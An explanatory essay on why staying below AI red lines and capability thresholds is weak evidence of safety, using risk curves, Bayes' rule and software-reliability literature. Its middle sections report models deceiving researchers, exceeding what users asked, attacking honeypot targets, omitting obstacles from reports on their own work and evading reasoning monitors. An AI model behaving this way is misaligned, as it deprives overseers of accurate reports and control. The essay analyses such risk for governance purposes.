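# Why staying below an AI red line is weak evidence that a system is safe

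## What an AI red line is, and what staying below one can mean

An AI red line is a ban, without exceptions, on some use, behaviour or capability of an artificial intelligence system. Scientists, diplomats and companies have proposed red lines against AI systems copying themselves, helping with biological weapons and deciding to launch nuclear missiles, among other things. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a petition to governments, reserves the term for things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

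Once a red line exists, a developer can claim that a system complies with it, meaning that the system has not crossed the line or does not reach it. This claim is easy to mistake for a claim that the system is safe. How strongly compliance supports that conclusion varies, because red lines prohibit different things and people mean different things by "below the line".

### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

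A red line on uses restricts what people do with AI. The main legal example is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets out the Act's outright bans. The organisers of the Global Call cite the Act's "unacceptable risk" tier, which covers applications banned throughout the Union. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of one of the Forum's councils, cites the Act's limits on AI-based video surveillance. Under a red line of this kind, the same camera software can be allowed or banned depending on who runs it and for what purpose.

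A red line on behaviours restricts what the system itself does, whether or not a user asked for it. Russell and his World Economic Forum co-authors give "no self-replication" and "no breaking into computer systems" as examples. They also imagine an AI agent that could fulfil a legitimate request by spying through a webcam, which a red line would forbid. They expect governments to enforce red lines on uses mostly through penalties after the fact, as with other rules for human conduct. For behaviours, they would add requirements that developers have to meet before release, at least where the harm is severe.

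A red line on capabilities restricts what a system is able to do, even if the system never does it. In practice these lines are mostly capability thresholds in company policies, which are levels of ability, defined in advance, at which the developer has to add stronger safeguards or stop.

### Where the idea came from

An early international proposal came from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from China and the West. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, whose Safe AI Forum co-hosted the meeting, lists among the participants Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The participants approved five red lines, published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement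 on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The lines cover systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or deceive.

The line on deception protects the evidence about the other four. The scientists wrote that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross those lines.

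The list also mixes behaviours with capabilities. On power, the scientists would forbid a system to "take actions", but on replication they would forbid it to "be able to" copy itself. Russell and his co-authors prohibit only the act of copying. The Global Call lists systems "capable of replicating" under behaviours. The difference matters because a system that could copy itself but never has would comply with a ban on the act and violate a ban on the ability.

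The Beijing group wanted governments to start immediately by registering AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. A country's access to world markets would depend on an international audit of whether its rules met common standards. The group also asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and said developers should have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines.

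The Global Call followed in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's 80th session. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run it. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It does not endorse a particular list of red lines. The signatories want an international agreement on red lines, "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. In their more detailed plan, the organisers would accept a lesser outcome by that date, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by ministers of willing states that opens talks on a treaty.

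Appeals for international rules on AI continued in the autumn of 2026. On 7 September, Ana-Maria Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that Volker Türk had asked the Human Rights Council for agreed international lines. Two weeks later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year,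 Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. Even if they meet that timetable, the framework could arrive most of a year after the Call's date.

### How a company threshold works

Developers mostly test their models against lines they set themselves. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, leading companies pledged to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. OpenAI had published a first version of its thresholds in December 2023. The April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research.

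For each area, OpenAI identifies how a model could lead to severe harm, a term it reserves for catastrophes, and sets a lower threshold, High, and an upper one, Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a Critical model, this duty begins during development, which OpenAI must halt until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

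In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Equipped with tools, and with no human intervention, it can find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many critical systems that are in real use and hardened, that is, well defended. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.
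- It can devise and carry out new strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets, from beginning to end, when someone gives it only a general goal.

The High threshold in the same area is closer to this than the names suggest. A model is High if it automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. Much of the difference is in how well defended the targets are, how many there are, and how novel the attack is. People have to judge whether a model meets these qualifiers.

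Before release, each model covered by the framework goes through automated tests that measure proxies for the dangerous ability. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI set beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, receives the results. It can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper work, such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside evaluators. If the scores stayed under their indicative thresholds, it can also conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and "recommend no further action". The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

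A capability threshold of this sort is looser than a red line in the strict sense, because a model may cross it and still be released. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the company's model Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. By November, OpenAI had given the same rating to two later models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and released them, according to the OpenAI safety document quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The organisers of the Global Call nonetheless present OpenAI's halt rule as a red line that is already in operation. The threshold may also change. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*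 (2026) linked the rewrite to models approaching or reaching Critical.

### Three meanings of "below the line"

Suppose a company reports that its system is below a red line on hacking. This could mean that the system has done nothing the line prohibits (a clean record), that evaluators looked for the prohibited capability and did not find it (a negative test), or that the system lacks the capability, whether or not anyone has looked for it (real inability).

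Let *t* be the threshold and *c* the ability the system really has. Real inability means *c* < *t*, and the distance *t* − *c* is the margin. Testers never see *c*, so they estimate it from the performance they manage to draw out of the system. Call this estimate *e*. A negative test means *e* < *t*. OpenAI regards the result of any one round of such testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in the world. If *e* is a lower bound on *c*, then *e* can be below the threshold while *c* is above it. A clean record is even less direct evidence of *c*, because it also depends on what the system tends to do, what people have asked of it and what its safeguards have stopped.

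OpenAI's models of summer 2026 show how these meanings can differ. The company turned the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation into traps, or "honeypots", to see whether a model would try to break into the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, while Astra, the newer model, never did. The tests were simulations in which the model had instructions to develop exploits, so the figures do not describe ordinary use. But if the red line is "no breaking into computer systems", only Astra stayed below it in these tests.

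The order is reversed on capability. OpenAI rated Astra Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that Sol had received the lower rating, High. A regulator who looked only at conduct in the honeypots would allow Astra and stop Sol, the opposite of the decision based only on the Critical threshold.

Astra's history shows the difference between test results and real ability. On 7 August OpenAI announced that, after several days of new evaluations, it could not rule out that the model was Critical. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the threshold, citing more evidence and further evaluations. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark for writing exploits, but the company worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the material in training. So it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 more recently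 disclosed flaws in V8, a piece of browser software, and Astra used two further flaws that were previously unreported. In expert-led sessions, the model assembled an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

Some training of Astra continued during those weeks, so the model may have changed a little. But the verdict could have changed even if the model had not. If *c* was above *t* throughout, "we cannot rule it out" and "it meets the threshold" were based on different amounts of evidence about the same ability. Similarly, Sol's High rating means that OpenAI did not find Critical capability in Sol, which does not establish that Sol lacked it.

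### From compliance to safety

The inference from a compliance claim to safety can now be put in four steps.

1. Nobody has observed the system crossing the line, in use or in tests.
2. So the system is below the line.
3. Whatever is below the line carries acceptably little risk.
4. So the system is safe, and whoever doubts it must show a crossing.

Step 1 is about what has been observed, which may be a clean record, negative tests or both. Step 2 is about the system itself. For a line on capabilities, it means that the system actually lacks the capability, and for a line on behaviours, that the system does not do the prohibited thing even when nobody is watching. Step 3 is more about the line than the system, since it depends on where people drew the line and on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains although the system has not crossed. Step 4 is the conclusion, together with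 a rule about the burden of proof under which the doubter loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

Few people would state the argument so baldly, but OpenAI came close in 2025. The company explained that, until then, its models' own limitations had given it confidence that "they were safe to deploy". Its evaluations had shown that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. This reasoning goes from test results to a lack of capability, then to low risk, and finally to safety. OpenAI limited its conclusion to the areas that its framework tracks, and it did not ask doubters to show that a model had crossed a red line.

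## How much risk can lie below the line

Even if a system really is below the line, the conclusion that it is safe depends on step 3 of the argument, the claim that any system below the line carries acceptably little risk.

Risk here means a spread of possible harms, each with its own frequency. A system might contribute to a single death once in ten years and to a hundred-death disaster once in a thousand years, and both belong to its risk. Safety engineers draw the whole spread as one curve, which they call an F–N curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, *N*. The height of the curve, *F*(*N*), is the number of events per year that kill at least *N* people. The curve never rises from left to right, because every event that kills at least 100 people also kills at least ten. Adding up its heights gives the expected number of deaths per year:

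expected deaths = *F*(1) + *F*(2) + *F*(3) + …

The sum works because an event that kills ten people adds its frequency to each of the first ten terms, so it is counted ten times.

If the red line is set at 1,000 deaths in one event, a system that stays below it has a curve that drops to zero before *N* = 1,000. The red line doesn't limit how high the curve can be to the left of that point.

### Two systems below the same line

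Here are two imaginary systems, with invented figures for the number of events each causes per year.

| | One-death events | Ten-death events | Hundred-death events | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.11 |
| System B | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 100 |

Neither system causes a 1,000-death event, so both comply with the red line. But B's expected harm is about 900 times A's. The gap could be wider, because the line limits the size of each event but not how often events happen.

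The line can also forbid a system that has lower expected harm than one it permits. Suppose system C causes one 1,000-death event every thousand years, on average, and no other harm. Its expected harm is one death per year, a hundredth of B's, yet the red line forbids C and permits B.

It is reasonable to give large events extra weight, because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a community in a way that the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents would not. If we square the number of deaths in each event before multiplying by its frequency, a 1,000-death event counts 100 times as much as a 100-death event. B then scores 5,500 and C scores 1,000, so B is still worse. C becomes worse only if we raise the number of deaths to a power of about 2.7 or more. Some people may want to weight disasters that heavily, especially irreversible ones, but they would have to argue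 for it.

### Where real lines sit

By "severe harm", OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, starts much lower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the requirements of this act and of European rules, gives the figures as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. (The act itself counts serious injuries along with deaths.)

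If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's figure is at least 40 times California's. System B's hundred-death events fall between the two, so they would be catastrophes by California's definition but not severe harm by OpenAI's.

Neither figure is itself a red line. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and restricts misleading statements about those risks, but it does not ban models that carry them. OpenAI uses its figure to decide which abilities need a capability threshold, but the thresholds are only loosely tied to the figure. For cybersecurity and biology, the upper two of the three risk tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* largely repeat the wording of High and Critical, even though the harms in question now start at about 50 deaths instead of thousands. This may be reasonable, since a model that helps a novice make a known biological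 weapon could contribute to an attack of either size. But it also means that nobody can tell from a rating below High how large the remaining harms might be.

California's definition also refers to a single incident, so a system that contributed to 25 incidents a year with 40 deaths each would never reach the threshold, despite 1,000 deaths in total. OpenAI similarly tracks a capability only if the severe harm would be felt immediately or could not be remedied. The harm must also be plausible, measurable and "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021.

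Some dangers therefore have no threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit these criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, restrictions on political campaigning, and monitoring for misuse. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about such weapons. But because these areas have no thresholds, a report that a model has crossed none is no evidence about them.

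### The levels that OpenAI dropped

The first version of OpenAI's framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium in the 2025 revision, explaining that they "were not operationally involved" in its work under the framework.

As Fortune pointed out, OpenAI had previously said that it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk. That limit applied to a model's score after safeguards, so a model with High ability could have qualified for release if its safeguards lowered the score to Medium. The revised rule dropped the named level of remaining risk and required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is a matter of judgement. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

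The revision also removed a distinction among models below High, so the public can no longer tell from a model's classification whether it is at the bottom of the scale or one step from High.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* partly fills this gap by describing a Tier 1, beneath the two tiers that resemble High and Critical. In cybersecurity, Tier 1 includes both models that are no more useful than public resources and models that give "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" with known methods of attack. The examples include campaigns against several organisations at once. In biology and chemistry, the tier ranges from models barely better than a search engine to models that lower barriers for experts, for instance by giving step-by-step procedures with specific parameters. Tier 1 therefore covers both nearly harmless models and models that could help with real attacks.

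A model reaches the High biological threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention. A model that only helped experts make known threats would be below both thresholds. There are fewer experts than novices, but experts are more likely to succeed.

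A model counts as Critical in AI research if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. A model that made progress four times as fast as in 2024 would not meet the second condition, though it could still meet the first.

### Why a capability threshold is not a risk threshold

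A risk threshold sets how much risk is too much. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), the governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest that one could say an AI system must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold covers only what a system can do. To estimate risk from capability, you also need to know how the system behaves, who can use it and how well the safeguards work.

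A simple model makes the difference clearer. For one kind of attack,

expected deaths per year = *a* × *g* × *p* × *h*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *g* is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, *p* is the probability that such an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the number of deaths if it does. A capability threshold mostly limits *p* and *h*.

Suppose a very capable model attracts 1,000 attempts a year. One in 1,000 gets past the safeguards, half of those succeed, and each success kills 100 people. The expected harm is 50 deaths a year. A much weaker model is open to anyone and attracts 100,000 attempts a year. Half get past its safeguards, one in 1,000 of those succeeds, and each success kills ten people. The expected harm is 500 deaths a year. The weaker model carries ten times the risk, although an attacker who gets past its safeguards is 500 times less likely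 to succeed. These figures are invented too, and the more capable model could easily be the riskier one. But a threshold based only on ability could block the first model while allowing the second.

OpenAI applied the same logic to Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026 despite the model's Critical rating, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Its case for release was based on safeguards and limits on access. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited help with hacking, while the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Automated classifiers and other safeguards add protection beyond the model's own refusals. OpenAI also planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

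In the change log of its 2025 framework, OpenAI noted that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". If so, risk can also increase without any increase in capability. If a developer lets users fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people could strip out its safeguards even though its original ability hasn't changed. OpenAI accounts for this in its framework by requiring a new assessment after significant changes of this kind.

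The acceptable level of risk can also shift. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. The safeguards required at a capability threshold could therefore weaken without the threshold changing.

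Attempts can also come from the system itself, in which case *a* depends on how often it does things nobody asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which rated the models below Critical, found that they went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the rates remained low. Under the Preparedness Framework, a tendency to undermine safeguards, for example through deception, leads to stricter requirements only if the model has also reached High or Critical in a tracked area.

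Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung regard risk thresholds as better in principle than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise developers to define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. This is sensible as long as estimates of risk are poor, but it means that being below a capability threshold is only as reassuring as the reasoning that connects the threshold to a level of risk. The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits OpenAI to deploying a model only if the remaining risk is "within acceptable levels", with a safety margin, but its section on accepting risk gives no figure for that level.

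### A model withdrawn for its conduct

Later in September 2026, OpenAI judged a model too unsafe to release for reasons unrelated to a crossed threshold. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that on 28 September the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

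Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. Gangwar (2026) similarly reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report, that the model failed to follow instructions during internal tests and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

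GPT-6.1 Astra is an imperfect example of a dangerous model below every line, because it may have crossed one or more of them. Its predecessor was Critical in cybersecurity, and it may well have been Critical too. Its deception might also have violated the red line that the Beijing scientists proposed, if it consistently misled people about how able or likely it was to cross the other lines. The case still shows that OpenAI's capability thresholds did not settle whether a model was safe enough. The company released the predecessor, which had crossed the higher threshold, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved.

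The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the same cybersecurity rating as Astra, but OpenAI reported in the safety document Mowshowitz discusses that the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

### Three bands instead of one line

British industrial safety has a longer tradition of deciding what to do about risks that are not bad enough to ban. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator for workplace safety, divides risks into three bands:

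- **Unacceptable.** The regulator rules out the activity whatever its benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances.
- **Tolerable.** People may accept the risk for the sake of the benefits, but only if the operator has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable. The operator has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.
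- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is so small that the regulator would not usually ask for more, unless a reasonable further measure is available.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that the tolerable band for a member of the public's risk of death should run from one in a million to one in 10,000 per year. A risk can therefore be nearly a hundred times smaller than the unacceptable level and still fall within this band, where the operator has to keep looking for ways to reduce it.

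OpenAI's two thresholds, High and Critical, also create three groups, but they sort models by ability rather than by risk as the British bands do. The lowest group is much wider than the lowest British band because it includes every model below High, from those with negligible risk to those just short of the threshold. For any of these models, OpenAI's advisory group may recommend no further action. Under the British approach, there would still be a duty to reduce a risk that fell below the intolerable level.

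The Executive also proposes to treat an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. System B causes such an accident every two years on average, which is 2,500 times as often as that limit. System A meets the criterion, but its operator would still have to look for affordable ways to prevent the remaining 0.11 deaths per year, unless the risk to each person was already in the lowest band.

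The Executive had single industrial sites in mind, so the figures would need rethinking before anyone applied them to an AI model with hundreds of millions of users. Regulators would also need estimates of how often accidents are likely to happen, which are much harder to produce for a new AI model than for a chemical plant with decades of accident data.

### What the defenders of red lines reply

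Defenders of red lines can answer that a red line marks what is intolerable and was never meant to certify everything else as safe. A ban on torture, for example, does not imply that every other way of treating prisoners is fine. Governments can also agree more easily on a short list of intolerable things than on a complete theory of acceptable risk, which matters if they want a treaty soon.

OpenAI says that its wider safety work covers many harms smaller than the "severe" ones its thresholds address, and that it set the bar high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The GPT-5.6 card describes some of that wider work. Before release, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with Sol writing the final reply, and used automatic labels to estimate how often the replies would break its rules. It predicted about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per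 100,000 turns, which would be 86,000 in a billion turns. The estimated rate of disallowed sexual content was 0.07%, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5, while the rate of disallowed responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. These estimates are for the model without its system-level safeguards, and most violations presumably do little damage. But the estimates are direct evidence about frequent, smaller harms, which a rating of High or Critical does not provide.

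The reply is a good defence of red lines, but accepting it means giving up step 3. If a line was never meant to certify what lies below it, a compliance claim alone cannot show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. A developer who wants to call the system safe needs other evidence, such as measured rates of lesser harms, tests of safeguards, or an estimate of the remaining risk.

Part of step 3 could still hold if most of the risk from AI lies in the largest disasters, which depends on how steeply the F–N curve falls. Suppose that the worst possible event kills ten million people, and that each tenfold increase in deaths makes events about three times rarer. Events with fewer than 1,000 deaths would then account for only about 0.5% of expected deaths, so a system that truly stayed below a 1,000-death line would avoid nearly all the risk. But if each tenfold increase makes events about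 30 times rarer, the smaller events account for about 97% of expected deaths, and staying below the line avoids very little of the risk. There is no record of large AI disasters from which to estimate the slope, so anyone who defends step 3 this way has to argue for a shallow slope using models of how such disasters could happen.

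## What a record without crossings shows

Step 3 assumes that the system is below the line, so somebody has to establish that first. For a system already in use, the usual evidence is its history, such as a year in which nobody has seen it cross. How much this should reassure us depends on how likely a crossing would have been if the system were unsafe.

### A clean year and Bayes' rule

Suppose a system is either below the line, in which case it never crosses, or unsafe, in which case it crosses in any given year with probability *q*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of each after a clean year (the upright bar means "given"):

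P(below | clean) = P(clean | below) × P(below) ÷ P(clean)

P(unsafe | clean) = P(clean | unsafe) × P(unsafe) ÷ P(clean)

Dividing the first line by the second gets rid of P(clean), which is hard to know, and leaves a simple relation between the odds before and after:

odds after = likelihood ratio × odds before

The likelihood ratio, P(clean | below) ÷ P(clean | unsafe), measures how much more probable a clean year is if the system is below the line than if it is unsafe. A system below the line is certain to have a clean year, and an unsafe one has a clean year with probability 1 − *q*, so the ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − *q*).

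Someone who is undecided starts at 50% confidence that the system is below the line, or odds of 1. If an unsafe system would have a 5% chance of crossing in a given year, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, and a clean year raises that confidence to 51%. If an unsafe system would have a 95% chance of crossing, the ratio is 20, and the same clean year raises confidence to 95%.

More clean years help, but slowly when *q* is small. If *q* is 5% a year and the years are independent, raising the probability that the system is below the line from 50% to 95% takes 58 clean years. The starting probability also matters. Someone who gave the system only a 10% chance of being below the line would reach 69% after one clean year of the more informative kind.

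All this assumes that people notice every crossing. If an unsafe system has a 95% chance of crossing but observers miss half of the crossings, it will appear clean 52.5% of the time. The ratio then drops from 20 to 1.9, and confidence that the system is safe reaches 66% instead of 95%.

A small *q* may reflect only what people have asked for and what the safeguards have stopped, rather than the safety of the system. This is especially likely when the red line is on capabilities.

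### The rule of three

Often nobody can put a figure on *q*. A related calculation asks how high the rate of crossings could be, given that none has happened yet. If each use leads to a crossing with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean uses in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* makes a long clean run implausible. By convention, statisticians put the limit at the value of *p* for which the clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

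(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms turns this into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three. If no event occurs in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*.

Zero crossings in 300 trials leaves an upper bound of 1% on the crossing rate. At ten million uses a day, a 1% rate would mean 100,000 crossings a day. The true rate may well be zero, but 300 trials without a crossing can't rule out a rate that high.

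Lowering the bound to one crossing a day would take 30 million clean trials, or three days of traffic on such a service. However heavy the traffic, a period without crossings leaves an upper bound of about three crossings in the next period of the same length. Three a year would be excellent for rude replies, but a clean year that is compatible with three crossings in the next one gives little reassurance about something people have judged intolerable under any circumstances.

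### Why AI use breaks the rule's assumptions

The rule of three applies only if every trial has the same probability of a crossing, the trials are independent, and later use resembles earlier use. All three conditions are doubtful for AI systems.

Developers replace their models every few months, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 and Astra, and a clean record for one model is only indirect evidence about the next. Even after a repair, a developer may need to build up a new record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an attempt to fix a fault may introduce a new one, with no limit to how much worse the program could become. They see no way to be confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards. Similarly, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that as the machine-learning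 core of a self-driving car evolves, the failures that its safety subsystem has to catch also change.

New users bring new situations. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, though engineers often speak of it as a property of the program alone. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. If a chatbot has answered homework questions for a year without trouble, we still don't know how it would behave with access to a hospital's computers.

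Attackers raise the risk further because they search for the rare prompts that cause a crossing instead of choosing inputs at random. Once someone publishes such a prompt, the chance of a crossing can go from one in a million for a typical user to near certainty for anyone who copies it.

Finally, many copies of a model can fail together because they have the same weights. If one copy mishandles a certain kind of request, the others probably will too. Suppose that ten million uses cover only 1,000 distinct situations, and that all copies do the same thing in the same situation. The evidence then amounts to 1,000 trials rather than ten million, and the upper bound is 0.3% of situations instead of 0.00003% of uses. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, hoping the programs would fail on different inputs. Using several versions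 improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the failures had been independent, partly because some inputs were hard for every version. Failures are likely to be even less independent among identical copies of a model.

The quality of the record matters as well as its length. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either lets a manoeuvre go ahead or steps in. The monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a danger. Salako and Muhammad found that a log that counts failures without recording which kind they were can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. They also point out that if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the outcome does not show whether braking was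 necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. This difficulty applies to any system with safeguards, so a year without harm from a heavily guarded AI model may reflect the safeguards rather than the safety of the model itself.

### Aircraft software and test miles

Engineers faced these problems decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. One common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

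They asked what an observer could conclude from a period of testing without failures. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derived a short formula. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another *t* hours is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. After a thousand clean hours, there is an even chance of another thousand but only a 9% chance of another 10,000. For an even chance of another billion, the observer would first need to see a billion clean hours, which would take about 114,000 years.

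An observer could start with a more favourable opinion, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on that opinion. In one of their examples, the observer wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but is prepared to test for only 1,000. The test can justify that conclusion only if the observer essentially believed in the million hours before it began. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) makes the same point about cars. When there are few failures or none, the conclusion is so sensitive to the starting assumptions that adding convenient ones is dangerous. The paper proposes conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the prior beliefs they can justify, then use whichever starting distribution fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the system. The 50% starting point in the earlier example is also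 just an assumption.

A developer's past successes are also weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a company has made *n* systems by the same method and all of them turned out well. If we start with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that the next one will turn out well as (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). By this formula, even after ten successes the next system has a 1 in 12 chance of failure. The formula also assumes that the next system is like the previous ones, which is a generous assumption for a new generation of AI models built to do things the last one couldn't.

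Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached similar conclusions at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testers running a single copy should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. Fixing faults during testing didn't make the approach feasible. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated the rate at which debugging had improved it and estimated that 23 faults would have to be removed before it was reliable enough. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that remain longest are the ones that very rarely cause failures.

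They found an exception. A system that receives only one input a month could meet the same standard after 16 days of testing, if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. Real-time control systems are nothing like this, but a language model is a little closer, since testers can send it millions of prompts without waiting for users to write them. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible. They thought their basic message still held, because testers now had to ask whether the simulated environment was faithful and whether the software that judged each output could be trusted. Deciding whether a flight computer gave the right answer is already hard, and it is harder to decide whether a language model's answer about chemistry would help a poisoner.

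Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the statistics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This is the rule of three again (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). It would take 100 cars about 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

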